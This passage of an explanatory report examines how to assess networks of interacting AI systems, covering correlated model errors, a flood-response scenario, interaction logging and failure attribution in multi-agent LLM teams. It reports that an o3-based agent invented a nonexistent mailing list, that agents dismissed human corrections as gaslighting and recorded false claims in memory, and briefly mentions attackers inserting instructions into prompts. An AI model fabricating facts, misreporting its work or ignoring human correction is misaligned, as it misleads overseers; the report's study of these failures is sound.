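# Assessing the trustworthiness of interacting AI systems

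## Why testing each AI system separately is not enough

Assessing interacting AI systems means finding out whether people have good reason to rely on systems that exchange information, instruct one another or act in the same environment. Developers mostly test such systems one at a time, by giving each one inputs, comparing its outputs with known answers and reporting a score. In use, however, one system may summarise reports for another that ranks requests, and the ranking may trigger a purchase that no person checks. Good scores for each system do not show whether the systems work together.

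An **AI agent** is an AI system that plans, acts through tools and responds to the results in a loop. Most current agents are built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, divides an LLM-based agent into a model that plans, a "harness" that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back, and a "scaffold" that gives the model tools and memory. The framework does not count a program that answers one question and stops as an agent, because it has no loop.

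A **link** is any channel by which one system affects another, such as a message, a data feed, a shared file or a market price. If one agent edits a calendar and another books rooms from it, they have a link even if they never exchange messages. A **network of AI systems** is two or more AI systems whose outputs or actions affect one another, with or without people between them. Some members may be agents and others programs that only forecast or classify.

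**Trustworthiness** is the property that would justify relying on a system for a stated use. It differs from trust, which is an attitude people can hold towards a bad system or withhold from a good one. The use must be stated because a network fit to sort invoices may be unfit to dispatch ambulances.

Ownership makes a large difference to what anyone can find out. When one organisation sets up several LLM agents to do a shared task, the result is an **agent team**, and that organisation can in principle read every record, change every instruction and switch the whole thing off. Systems with different owners often meet without any such plan. A customer's agent fills in a form that an insurer's agent reads; one firm's trading program moves a price to which another firm's program responds. Here nobody sees the whole, and the owners may want different things. (The Australian framework builds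 its three tiers of governance on this difference.)

### How common such networks are

In August 2026, Reid and colleagues reported that companies rarely designed AI agents to coordinate with each other, based on consultations with people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups. Coding was the exception, as commercial coding agents already start "worker" agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. In some customer-service systems, a routing agent passes a query to a specialist, but usually in a single hand-off with the full context attached, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. The sample was small (they thank ten people for the consultations), and they call their picture a snapshot.

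Later publications suggest faster adoption, though their figures are hard to reconcile. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), based on 204 leaders of American organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, reported that 18% were orchestrating several agents across workflows in the second quarter, up from 9%. In September KPMG reported that 25% were "actively developing or implementing" multi-agent systems, compared with 6% in the previous two quarters. The 6% is consistent with the earlier 18% only if the two figures measure different things. The September page also describes the 25% as organisations that "have deployed" such systems, which is a much stronger claim.

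Deloitte reported in August that 15% of organisations used several orchestrated agents at scale, 43% were expanding their use of agents, and 42% were still testing agents or had a few in place. The survey covered 501 senior business leaders between April and June, according to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). The three shares add up to 100%, so the sample seems to include only organisations that already test or use agents, and the 15% figure would be lower across all companies. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) also finds that only a small minority of enterprises have agents in meaningful production, and calls scaled multi-agent systems "rarer still".

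*Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) describes interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries. In these organisations, agentic AI (generally meaning several coordinated agents) was moving from pilot projects into ordinary workflows. None reported unrestricted autonomy, and many required a person to approve the next step once agents reached a certain point. The interviews are useful evidence about practice, but they cannot show how common such systems are, because they cover only 25 organisations, all of which had something to describe.

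The safest reading of these surveys is that a small but growing share of large firms run agent teams. The surveys cover only networks that somebody built deliberately. Reid and colleagues also found that employees' separate agents may interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases, and that consumers' agents are starting to use services that companies designed for people. A firm could therefore have agents in a network even if it truthfully reports having no multi-agent system.

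### Reliability in a chain and in a vote

Suppose a task passes through ten steps, each of which succeeds 99% of the time, and an error at any step spoils the result. Suppose also that the errors are independent: a failure at one step makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all ten steps succeed is then

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904,

or about 90.4%. Every step has an excellent score and the chain fails nearly one time in ten. With a hundred steps the figure falls to about 37%.

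Chains of this length are realistic. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 systems in production or pilot use. They found that 68% of these agents run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Teams told them that they keep the number low on purpose, in part because planning is unpredictable. (The authors warn against treating such percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence.)

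The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently, but this assumption does little harm in a chain. If all ten steps always failed on the same cases, the chain would succeed 99% of the time; if no two ever failed on the same case, it would succeed 90% of the time. Assuming independence gives about 90.4%, which is close to the bottom of that range. A more serious weakness is that testers measured each step's 99% success rate on inputs they chose. In a working chain, step seven receives whatever step six produces, including its mistakes. Step seven may do much worse on those, or it may notice and repair them, in which case the chain does better than calculated. Only testing the connected steps can show which happens.

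The usual remedy for unreliable steps is to add checkers. Suppose three checkers are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the majority answer is used. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If the three always err together, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as a single checker. If their answers always match on half of the questions and their errors are independent on the rest, the majority is right 93.6% of the time.

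When several systems make errors together, called **correlated errors**, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose three checkers are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong at once only one time in a thousand, so a unanimous verdict is right about 99.9% of the time. If their errors always coincide, every verdict is unanimous and one in ten is wrong. An operator who sees three matching verdicts cannot tell which case applies, and neither can a tester who examines the checkers one by one, because each scores 90% in both cases.

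### How alike the errors of language models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 LLMs to test whether buying models from different companies provides independence. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. They left out questions that either model got right because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right.

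When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time on average. Each question there has three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would have matched a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42.3%, against 12.7% for random choice. Nearly every pair exceeded the random rate. Models from the same company, with the same underlying architecture or of similar size matched more often, as expected, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for those shared features. The best models from two rival firms are therefore less independent than a designer who picks them might expect. In an extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both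 got wrong.

Kim and colleagues showed how shared mistakes affect grading and selection. When they used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, models weaker than the one that supplied the key got scores that were too high, because wrong answers counted as right when the key contained the same mistake. They also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen LLM, around 20% got none. Kim and colleagues note that some of these applicants may have been a poor fit for the job.

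Variety among models matters, but greater accuracy can outweigh it. In another simulation, employers competed for applicants. Those using the newest models from different companies hired better candidates than those using a random mixture, because the newest models were more accurate, even though their errors were more alike.

The 60% figure covers only cases where two models are both wrong. It doesn't measure how often that happens, so it can't be used in the voting calculation above. It does matter for the rule "accept an answer if two models agree". On four-option questions, that rule would let through about 1.8 times as many joint failures as it would if wrong answers fell at random. Some of the matching may occur because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest, or nearer to the truth, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The answer key is also sometimes wrong. *LLMs and the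 Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on some 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got "wrong". On one of them all 37 gave the same answer, and the paper attributes such agreement to a flawed test. Faulty questions will inflate the 60% figure somewhat, but they would hardly explain why it varies with company, architecture and accuracy. Multiple-choice questions are also a narrow sample of what agents do, and the newest models in the hiring exercise date from 2024.

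### Failures without a faulty part

A network can also fail when no component has made a mistake. As Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". One of their examples is the arrival of a new employee, which requires coordination between a personnel agent, an agent that grants computer access and an agent that sets up pay. Suppose the personnel agent enters a provisional starting date, and the pay agent treats every date in that field as confirmed. Someone who never started work then receives a salary. Each agent would still pass its own test, because the personnel agent recorded the date it had and the pay agent paid according to the record.

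AI systems that each work correctly can fail together even more easily when they have different owners. Suppose two hospitals' purchasing agents read the same supplier's stock list, which shows 100 units. Each agent follows its instructions and orders 80, so together they order 160. Neither hospital could have found the problem by testing its own agent more thoroughly.

One can fairly say that there is always a fault somewhere, in this case with whoever let two buyers order from a list that does not reserve stock. This is the most useful way to look at such cases because it helps an investigator know where to look. But the fault is in how the agents are linked, which a test of either agent alone does not cover. Reid and colleagues argue that governance has to target the system of interacting agents, since some outcomes have no single point of failure.

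Contact between agents can also correlate their errors, the problem raised by the voting calculation. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues lists six kinds of failure, including "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors when they should judge independently. Three checkers that err independently in the laboratory might all make the same mistake once they can read what the others wrote. The report explains how such failures could arise and how to look for them, but it does not count them, and how often they happen in real deployments is unknown.

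### Mapping, logging, stress testing and audit

There are four main ways to examine a whole network. One is mapping, which records which systems take part, what passes along each link, who owns each end, and where a person stands between systems. In a flood response, for instance, an investigator might use a map to trace a delivery of supplies back to the forecast that prompted it. Mapping takes few resources and needs no access to a model's internals, but a map contains only the links that somebody knew about or went looking for.

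An **interaction log** stores the actual exchanges between systems and the changes to anything they share. A **trace** is the recorded sequence of one agent's inputs, reasoning text, actions and results. A system trace joins the traces of several agents with the messages between them. Monitoring means reading these records while the network runs, so that somebody can step in. After a failure, investigators use the records for **failure attribution**, which means establishing which system and which step caused it. Monitoring and failure attribution both depend on **coverage**, the share of the relevant activity that the available records contain.

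A **stress test** runs the assembled network under deliberately bad conditions. In **fault injection**, the most common form in the cases that follow, testers introduce a chosen error, delay or outage at a chosen point and observe whether the network contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. This directly tests how step seven handles a bad result from step six. The weakness of stress testing is the **validity gap**, the difference between what a test measures and how the network behaves in use. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing this gap in stages, moving from simulation to limited deployment and then to wider deployment. They also recommend comparing results from several methods, because current understanding of LLMs does not justify relying on any one method.

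In a **system-level audit**, someone other than the operators examines the whole network against stated criteria. Auditors may use maps, logs and stress tests. Before deployment, they can check the design and the test results. After deployment, they can compare these with what the network did, if the owners kept the records and will hand them over. One organisation can grant that access for an agent team, but when the systems belong to different owners, every owner has to agree or some authority has to compel them.

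## A flood response that depends on several AI systems

After a flood, separate organisations may photograph the water, map it, plan the routes and deliver the aid, and none of them can make the others open their records. In *Multi-AI Complex Systems in Humanitarian Response*, Aylett-Bullock and Luengo-Oroz (2022) used such a response to explain how AI systems that each pass their own assessment can go wrong together. The paper comes from UN Global Pulse, a United Nations data-science initiative, and they offered it as a first exposition of the problem for the humanitarian field. They invented the flood scenario, basing it on real workflows. It illustrates how a network might fail, but they report no measurements or observed failures from which to estimate how often this happens.

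### From the satellite image to the delivery

In the scenario, an external provider automatically supplies satellite images. Some providers use AI models to pick images with little cloud or to correct for cloud. An analyst then uses another AI system to detect water and produces a flood map. The planning team feeds the map into its own AI model, which identifies the worst-affected population and plans a route to it. The response team receives the plan and a copy of the flood map, then sets out with the aid.

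An early error can pass through every later step. Suppose the provider's cloud correction fills a gap in the image with dry ground, when in fact the river has covered a bridge there. The analyst's system finds no water, the map shows an open road, and the planned route crosses the bridge. The planning model has worked properly with the map it had. Nor would the planners have much reason to query the map, since the scenario allows for everyone treating incoming data as reliable until they see otherwise. (LLM agents do not seem much better at this: Reid and colleagues cite a study of a three-agent pipeline in which later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.)

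Feedback travels the other way, by more than one route. Affected people may tell the response team that it has come to the wrong place or that there is a better road. The response team can pass this to the planners or, because it also has the flood map, complain directly to the analyst. The planners may also conclude that the map was wrong and contact the analyst themselves. The analyst may therefore hear about one failed delivery twice or not at all. Aylett-Bullock and Luengo-Oroz think the analyst is unlikely to report anything to the image provider, so the people responsible for the flooded-bridge error would probably never hear about it.

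### How feedback can damage a working model

Teams use feedback to update their models, so a complaint sent to the wrong team can introduce new errors. Suppose the flood map correctly shows a road as dry. The planning model sends a heavy lorry along it, but the lorry cannot cross a weak bridge and the driver turns back. The response team reports that the map showed an impassable road as open. The analyst marks the road as flooded and retrains the detection model with this "correction". The model is now more likely to classify similar dry roads as flooded, and later plans will avoid roads that lorries could have used. The response team then reports a real map error to the planners, so both teams are now correcting their models for errors that those models did not make.

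Suppose 100 deliveries fail, 60 because of the flood map and 40 because of the route plan, and staff blame the right system 70% of the time for both kinds of failure. Of the 60 map failures, staff report 42 to the map team and 18 to the planners. Of the 40 planning failures, they report 28 to the planners and 12 to the map team. The map team therefore gets 54 reports, 12 of them wrong (22%), and the planners get 46, 18 of them wrong (39%). The planners get worse feedback only because the map causes more failures for staff to misreport.

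The imbalance grows if the planners improve their model. Suppose they eliminate 30 of their 40 failures and nothing else changes. They now receive 7 correct reports and 18 wrong ones, so 72% of their feedback is wrong. In general, if the map causes a share *p* of the failures and staff blame the right system with probability *a*, the wrong share of the planners' reports is

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

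This exceeds one half whenever *p* is greater than *a*. If staff are right 70% of the time, most reports to the planners are wrong once the map causes more than 70% of the failures. A planning team that retrained its model on every report could undo earlier improvements.

The arithmetic leaves out several factors. Twelve wrong corrections would hardly affect a model trained on many thousands of images, but they could noticeably affect one that the analyst has adapted to a single flood. The analyst can also recheck the image before accepting a report. And some failures occur even when every system works correctly, such as when the water rises after the satellite has passed.

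Whether anyone checks the feedback probably matters more than how much of it is wrong. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) draws a similar contrast for language models that learn from web pages partly written by language models. Quality can hold steady if people correct the false material before the models learn from it, but may decline with each round if software collects it without checking. The paper's argument, like the flood scenario, rests on constructed cases.

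### The general problem for humanitarian work

Aylett-Bullock and Luengo-Oroz object that the humanitarian field assesses AI one tool at a time. Its ethical guidelines and risk assessments consider how a system affects its surroundings, but not that those surroundings may contain other AI systems. Even if every model in the flood response had passed an ethical risk assessment and had a sound update procedure, the whole system could still show what they call "emergent erratic behavior".

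Unusual cases make this worse because an AI model often performs badly on inputs unlike those in its training data. Each model in a network has different training data, so a flood might resemble the detection model's training data and still produce a map unlike any the planners trained their model on. If nobody passes on the uncertainty, the response team may be far too confident in the route.

Accountability also becomes harder to assign. The planning team is in theory answerable for the route, but it can fairly reply that it acted on the best information it had. Each team further up the chain can say the same. Affected people also lose influence. A community may have helped design the tool its members use, but other systems can change its inputs without the community knowing.

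The journal Alternatives Humanitaires describes a real case in which GANNET, a crisis analysis tool, drew on government propaganda made to look like crisis updates. The propaganda reached the tool's output before people caught it. This supports the part of the flood scenario in which errors travel forward. The other part, in which misdirected feedback gradually spoils a good model, has no documented humanitarian case yet.

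### Testing which system was at fault

Software developers met the same difficulty in a much smaller setting. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that captions photographs in three steps. A detector lists the things in the picture, a language model turns the list into candidate sentences without access to the picture, and a ranking model picks the best sentence. When the caption is bad, all three components may be partly responsible.

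The researchers dealt with this by repairing one component at a time. Paid workers corrected a component's output, the researchers ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and other workers rated the new caption. Before any repairs, only 57.8% of 1,000 images had a satisfactory caption. Repairing the detector improved results by 18%, the language model by 3% and the ranking model by 27%. The designers had wrongly assumed that the detector was the better component to improve.

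Some repairs made the caption worse. In one case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers removed the computer from the list, the language model produced a sentence about a person, because it assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses. Nushi and colleagues point out that developers sometimes tune a component to suppress the errors of the one before it, so that correcting the earlier component exposes new failures. The same could happen to the flood planners if they spent months adjusting their model to compensate for a bad map and then corrected the map.

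The method would suit the flood response, because people can read and correct both maps and routes. After a failed delivery, someone could draw the map as it should have been and run the planning model again. If the new route avoids the obstacle, the map was at least part of the cause. If the route stays the same, the complaint should go to the planners. The test needs a saved copy of the planning model from that day and someone with time to run it. It also handles only one pass through the chain. Nushi and colleagues excluded systems with loops, and the slow damage from misdirected feedback happens in a loop.

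### Mapping the network

Aylett-Bullock and Luengo-Oroz recommend mapping the flow of information at the start of a project and want model developers to tell others which data and model versions they use. They give no procedure, but their advice can be turned into five steps.

1. List every AI system and every person or team that passes something on, including outside suppliers.
2. For each link, write down what passes along it, how old it is, and which version of which model produced it.
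3. Draw the feedback routes separately, and note who decides whether a report leads to a change in a model.
4. Mark any source that feeds more than one system, because it can cause correlated errors.
5. For each link, name someone who can stop it, and check that this person knows.

The result for the flood response might look like this, with invented dates and version numbers.

| Link | What passes | Feedback route | Who can stop it |
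|---|---|---|---|
| Provider to analyst | Image of 3 June; cloud model 2.1 | None | Provider; analyst can reject the image |
| Analyst to planners | Flood map 7; detection model 1.4 | Planners email the analyst | Analyst |
| Analyst to response team | Flood map 6; detection model 1.3 | Team leader phones the analyst | Analyst |
| Planners to response team | Route plan from flood map 7; planning model 3.0 | Team leader phones the planners | Planners; team leader can refuse the route |
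| Response team to affected people | Aid | People speak to the drivers | Team leader |

This table shows two problems that no single team would be likely to notice. First, nobody can report an error to the image provider. Second, the response team has flood map 6, while the planners used map 7, so a driver who compares the route with the map may see a contradiction and blame a system that was right. The route also depends on the flood map, so if both show a road as open, their agreement is not additional evidence that it is open.

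Darius and colleagues have since published a more formal notation called Agentology. It uses different symbols for people, for programs that always give the same output for the same input, and for programs that do not. Solid arrows show the order of processes, and dashed arrows show feedback, which may reinforce or restrain an earlier process. Another symbol marks links where one system responds to a change that another has made in their surroundings, without any message between them. Such links are easy to forget in a table organised by messages. Darius and colleagues tried the notation on two invented cases, an electricity grid and a social welfare system, so we can still only guess how useful it would be in an emergency.

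Model versions may seem a fussy thing to record in the middle of a flood. They belong on the map because a better model can make the network worse. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call this a self-defeating improvement: a new version of one model does better on its own test, but a model that uses its output does worse, even after retraining on the new input. They demonstrated it in a system that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of camera images. To explain it, they compare the later model with the best one possible and split the shortfall into three parts:

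shortfall = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error.

An update that improves the flood map could still increase any of these errors for the planners. The upstream error rises if the new detection model classifies more land correctly overall but does worse on roads, which the planners need to know about. The approximation error rises if the planning model is too simple to use the better map, and the estimation error rises if there are too few past floods to retrain it on. An analyst who sees only the map's own score would call the update a success. With the version shown on the map, the planners can at least check whether their failures began on the day of the update.

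### Keeping the map current

Humanitarian organisations already have a procedure for drawing maps like this, though for data and not for AI models. *Understanding Data Ecosystems* (2022) describes the procedure. It comes from the Centre for Humanitarian Data at OCHA, the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian work. Each organisation first keeps a register of its data activities, with their purpose, the people responsible, the tools, the sharing arrangements and the rules that apply. Coordination groups then combine the registers, and OCHA usually compiles them for the whole response before drawing a map of how data moves between organisations. The Centre suggests starting on a whiteboard and leaving out some details to keep the map legible.

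Adding columns for model versions and feedback routes, which the Centre's list of typical entries lacks, would be fairly easy. Keeping the map of systems up to date would be harder, because the Centre recommends an annual update, while during a response the analyst may issue a new flood map every day and the image provider may change its cloud model without notice. There are also good reasons to keep parts of the map of systems secret. The Centre advises publishing registers by default, but in a conflict even the fact that someone is collecting certain data can be sensitive.

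Experience in finance suggests that registers contain many errors even when the law requires them. Under a European Union regulation on digital resilience, financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Nearly 1,000 firms submitted registers in a trial run in 2024. ESMA (2024), one of the three supervisory authorities that ran the trial, reported that 6.5% of the registers analysed passed all 116 data-quality checks, and half of the rest failed fewer than five. The supervisors said they had expected about this quality from a best-effort exercise. Aid organisations would have less time for the task and no regulator to correct them.

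It would help if each product carried its own details. A flood map could state its date, source image and model version, and the route plan could copy these and add its own. Most of the second column of the table could then be filled in from these records. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026) describes a pilot of a disaster-alert system that logged the time, model version and data sources for every recommendation. Municipal staff had worried about who would be responsible for a wrong recommendation, and the paper credits the logging with raising their trust ratings, which averaged 4.4 out of 5. The pilot suggests that recording these details is practical, although it covered one alert system rather than a chain with several owners, and the ratings measure trust, not trustworthiness.

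Labels of this kind show only the links that someone declared. If a driver starts using a commercial navigation app, the response depends on another AI system, but no document records it. Someone still has to ask people what they actually use, both at the start of each emergency and after each failure that cannot be explained from the map.

### Who could own the network

Aylett-Bullock and Luengo-Oroz suggest assigning "owners" or "regulators" to oversee the whole network, even if they do not own or control each component. The proposal does not answer the difficult questions of who would appoint such an owner and what powers it would have.

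OCHA is the obvious candidate because it already compiles the registers and draws the maps, but it coordinates other organisations and does not command them. The IASC, the committee through which UN agencies and other aid organisations agree common policies, makes each organisation responsible for its own data management in its guidance *Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023). The guidance also acknowledges that practice is often inconsistent and that data-protection law applies differently to UN bodies, international charities and local ones. A national disaster agency would have legal authority over some of the participants but little over a satellite company abroad. In a civil war, aid organisations might also not want the government to oversee their data.

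An owner without control risks being blamed for failures it could not prevent. Having an owner might still be worthwhile if the participants agreed to give it a few modest powers, such as the right to hear of model changes before they take effect and to tell everyone to stop using a particular map. The most useful power might be to receive all reports of failed deliveries and decide which team should investigate. In the invented example, staff sent 30 of 100 reports to the wrong team. If a central desk raised the accuracy from 70% to 90%, the share of each team's incoming reports that belonged to the other team would fall from 22% to 7% for the map team and from 39% to 14% for the planners. The participants would have to agree to send reports through the desk, but it would need no authority over their models.

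Voluntary agreements of roughly this kind exist. According to the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data, humanitarian organisations in 21 countries have adopted at least one of the IASC's recommended actions since 2021, most often a protocol for sharing information. This shows that independent organisations will sign a common document in an emergency, but not how well they keep to it. These protocols also cover data, not changes to models.

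The owner would also need someone to call in each organisation. Utkar (2026) reports in *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* that questions about who maintains the data and retrains the models often arise only after a tool's initial development. He writes for Omdena, which works on such tools, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

### Stress testing the whole response

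The paper's other main proposal is to stress test the network with the participation of every organisation that supplies an input. The organisers of the flood response could replay a past flood before the next rainy season. They could erase a flooded road from the map, withhold the latest image for two days, or switch to a new detection model without warning. They would then record whether the map was accurate, whether the route was sensible given the map, and whether the aid would have arrived. Aylett-Bullock and Luengo-Oroz ask for such technical exercises to find out when a network is unsafe even though each of its parts is safe.

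A replay could also measure how well people identify which system caused a failure. The organisers would know the cause because they planted each fault, so they could ask the response team and count the correct answers. This would replace the invented 70% with a measured figure, without access to any model's internals.

Separate authorities can rehearse together even across a difficult border. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) applies lessons from disaster communication to recent incidents with AI agents. It cites a simulated earthquake exercise by Israeli and Jordanian responders, who also developed a joint operating procedure, and argues that independent AI laboratories and cloud companies need a similar procedure, reached by consensus. The exercise is an encouraging precedent for coordination between responders, but it helps less with the behaviour of AI systems that use one another's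 outputs, which it did not address.

No published study appears to have run a whole-network stress test on a humanitarian response, or to have tested having a network owner. Part of the reason may be practical. Planting a false flood map during a real emergency could send aid to the wrong village, so organisers have to use replays, which differ considerably from a real response and so limit what the results can show. The image provider might decline to take part, or might process the old images with a newer model than the one it used at the time. Staff in an exercise are rested and know they are being observed. Feedback from affected people is the hardest part to reproduce, because nobody in a replay is waiting for aid.

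## Finding the agent that caused a failure from the logs

The owner of an agent team can store and read every record, which no one in the flood response could do. Investigators still have to work out which of perhaps a hundred recorded steps caused the failure, and neither people nor language models do this reliably.

### What an interaction log must hold

An investigator needs to know what each agent did, what information it had at the time, and what it changed for the other agents. Recording this takes at least eight log entries for each step.

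| Entry | What to store | What an investigator cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent instance | The running copy that acted, as well as the name of its model | Which of two copies of the same model made the mistake |
| Principal | The person or organisation for whom the agent acted | Whose instructions it was following |
| Message | Full text, sender and recipients | Which agents had received a false claim |
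| Action | The tool the agent used and the exact input | Whether an agent that reported sending an email really sent one |
| Result | Everything the tool returned | Whether the source was wrong or the agent misread it |
| Time | Start and finish, by a shared clock | Which of two agents acted first |
| Version | The model, the software around it and its standing instructions | Whether a later rerun tests the same system |
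| Shared changes | Each file before and after, and who read it | How an error reached agents that never got a message about it |

The version entry has to cover the harness as well as the model. Reid and colleagues note that the harness may contain the checkpoints at which a person approves an action, so an update to it could remove an approval step while the model stays the same. For messages, *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) stores both the user's original request and the "effective prompt", the text the model actually received. The two differ if, for example, an attacker has inserted an instruction into the prompt. An investigator who had only the original request would then blame the agent for ignoring it.

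### A contact list that never existed

Changes to shared files are easy to leave out of a log because they aren't sent as messages. A 2025 episode in the AI Village, where agents built on different companies' models each have a computer and share a group chat, shows why they matter. Four agents were trying to organise an event for 100 people. According to the *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, which runs the Village, the agent built on OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create the list and made an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although several people repeatedly told them the file had never existed. Claude Opus 4 eventually "rebuilt" the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and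 the help desk.

Someone who read only the chat could easily believe that the list existed, because one agent had mentioned it, others were discussing it, and there was a file with a suitable name. A record of file changes would show that Sonnet created the file after o3's message and left it empty. A full log would also show no download, import or email that could have supplied 93 addresses. That absence is good evidence only if the investigator knows that the log covers every place the addresses could have come from.

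The agents' own memories are a poor substitute for a log. Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that each agent there updates its memory file after 40 actions and summarises the file when it grows too long. After a few rounds of this, the file may keep a conclusion but lose the doubts that originally came with it. In one game, the agents voted out an agent that had stopped working. An administrator confirmed that the cause was a technical fault, but one of the other agents still recorded in its memory that the removed agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

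Even a good log can mislead readers about what it proves. Kozobarich describes agents that spent a day searching for a document that didn't exist. They had logs of the search and of their discussions, and they treated a human's correction as gaslighting. The logs proved only that the agents had searched, not that the document existed.

### The kinds of failure in agent teams

One episode cannot show which failures are common. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, the software kits with which developers build agent teams. Experts first read a smaller set of traces and built categories from the problems they saw. They arrived at 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

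- Problems in the design of the team made up 44.2% of the failures. Examples are agents that repeat steps or do not know when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents made up 32.3%, as when one agent ignores what another has told it.
- Problems with checking the result made up 23.5%, including checks that were missing or wrong.

To find out whether the categories were clear enough for different people to apply, the researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa. It corrects for agreement by chance:

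κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two annotators agree on 94% of labels and would agree on 50% by guessing, their kappa is (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88. Three annotators reached this kappa on 15 traces, which is high agreement on a small sample. An LLM then labelled most of the 1,642 traces, and its agreement with the human labels was lower, at 0.77. The percentages for the three groups therefore depend mainly on the LLM's judgement.

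The shares have also changed between versions of the paper. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes the earlier shares of 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, from an analysis of about 200 traces. The order of the groups is the same, and is probably safer to rely on than the exact figures. Since the shares add up to 100%, they describe the mix of failures, not how often a team fails.

An organisation can make a similar list for its own agents without reading thousands of traces. In an appendix, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels within 17 broader categories. Random samples of 50 runs were enough to recover all the broader categories and 81% of the detailed labels. Recovering 99% of the detailed labels took 2,000 runs, because some problems, such as one agent misreading a tool's output, were very rare.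 A small sample will therefore miss rare failures, which may be the dangerous ones.

### How seldom later agents repair an early error

A list of failure types doesn't show which step caused a particular run to fail. That depends partly on whether later agents catch earlier mistakes. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured this in teams of three agents. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the problem after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviewed the result. Eight combinations of three models answered 673 multiple-choice questions on programming, logic and general exam subjects. Every agent had to commit to an answer, so it was easy to see where an answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

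The planners gave about 900 wrong answers in 5,384 attempts, and the teams ended with about 690. The executors and critics thus reduced the number of errors by a little under a quarter, after allowing for the new ones they made. On the logic questions, the reduction was only about 9%. (These figures come from adding up the error counts and accuracies in the paper. The repair rates that Barrak reports, from 1.3% to 10%, are lower because they seem to be shares of all questions, including those that the planner had already got right.)

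The team's accuracy depended a good deal on which models followed the planner. GPT-4o, as planner, was wrong on 40% of the exam questions. When two more copies of GPT-4o followed it, the team's final answer was wrong 23% of the time. With Claude Sonnet 4 as executor and Gemini 2.5 Pro as critic, this fell to 9%. Some of the difference may come from correlated errors among the copies of GPT-4o, but Gemini was also by far the best model on these questions and got only 8% wrong on its own.

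Barrak also assigned blame by a fixed rule. The critic was at fault if it changed a correct answer to a wrong one, the executor was at fault if it did so and no other agent restored the answer, and the planner was at fault for every other failure. The rule therefore blamed the planner whenever all three agents were wrong, even if the executor would have rejected a correct plan. This makes the paper's conclusion that most failures begin with the planner less surprising. Applying the rule also requires the correct answer to every question, which nobody has when a team of agents is doing real work.

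### Asking a language model to find the decisive step

In most tasks, the agents don't each have to give an answer that someone can mark right or wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an LLM could read the log of a failed run and name the responsible agent and the step at which things went wrong. The dataset, Who&When, has 184 failed runs from 127 agent teams that were trying to answer practical questions using web search, file reading and similar tools. The teams are less varied than one might expect from their number, because a program generated 126 of them. Those teams' logs have at most ten steps. The remaining 58 runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team whose logs have up to 130 steps.

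The step to look for is the **decisive error**, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these by discussion.

The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o and compared three ways of searching:

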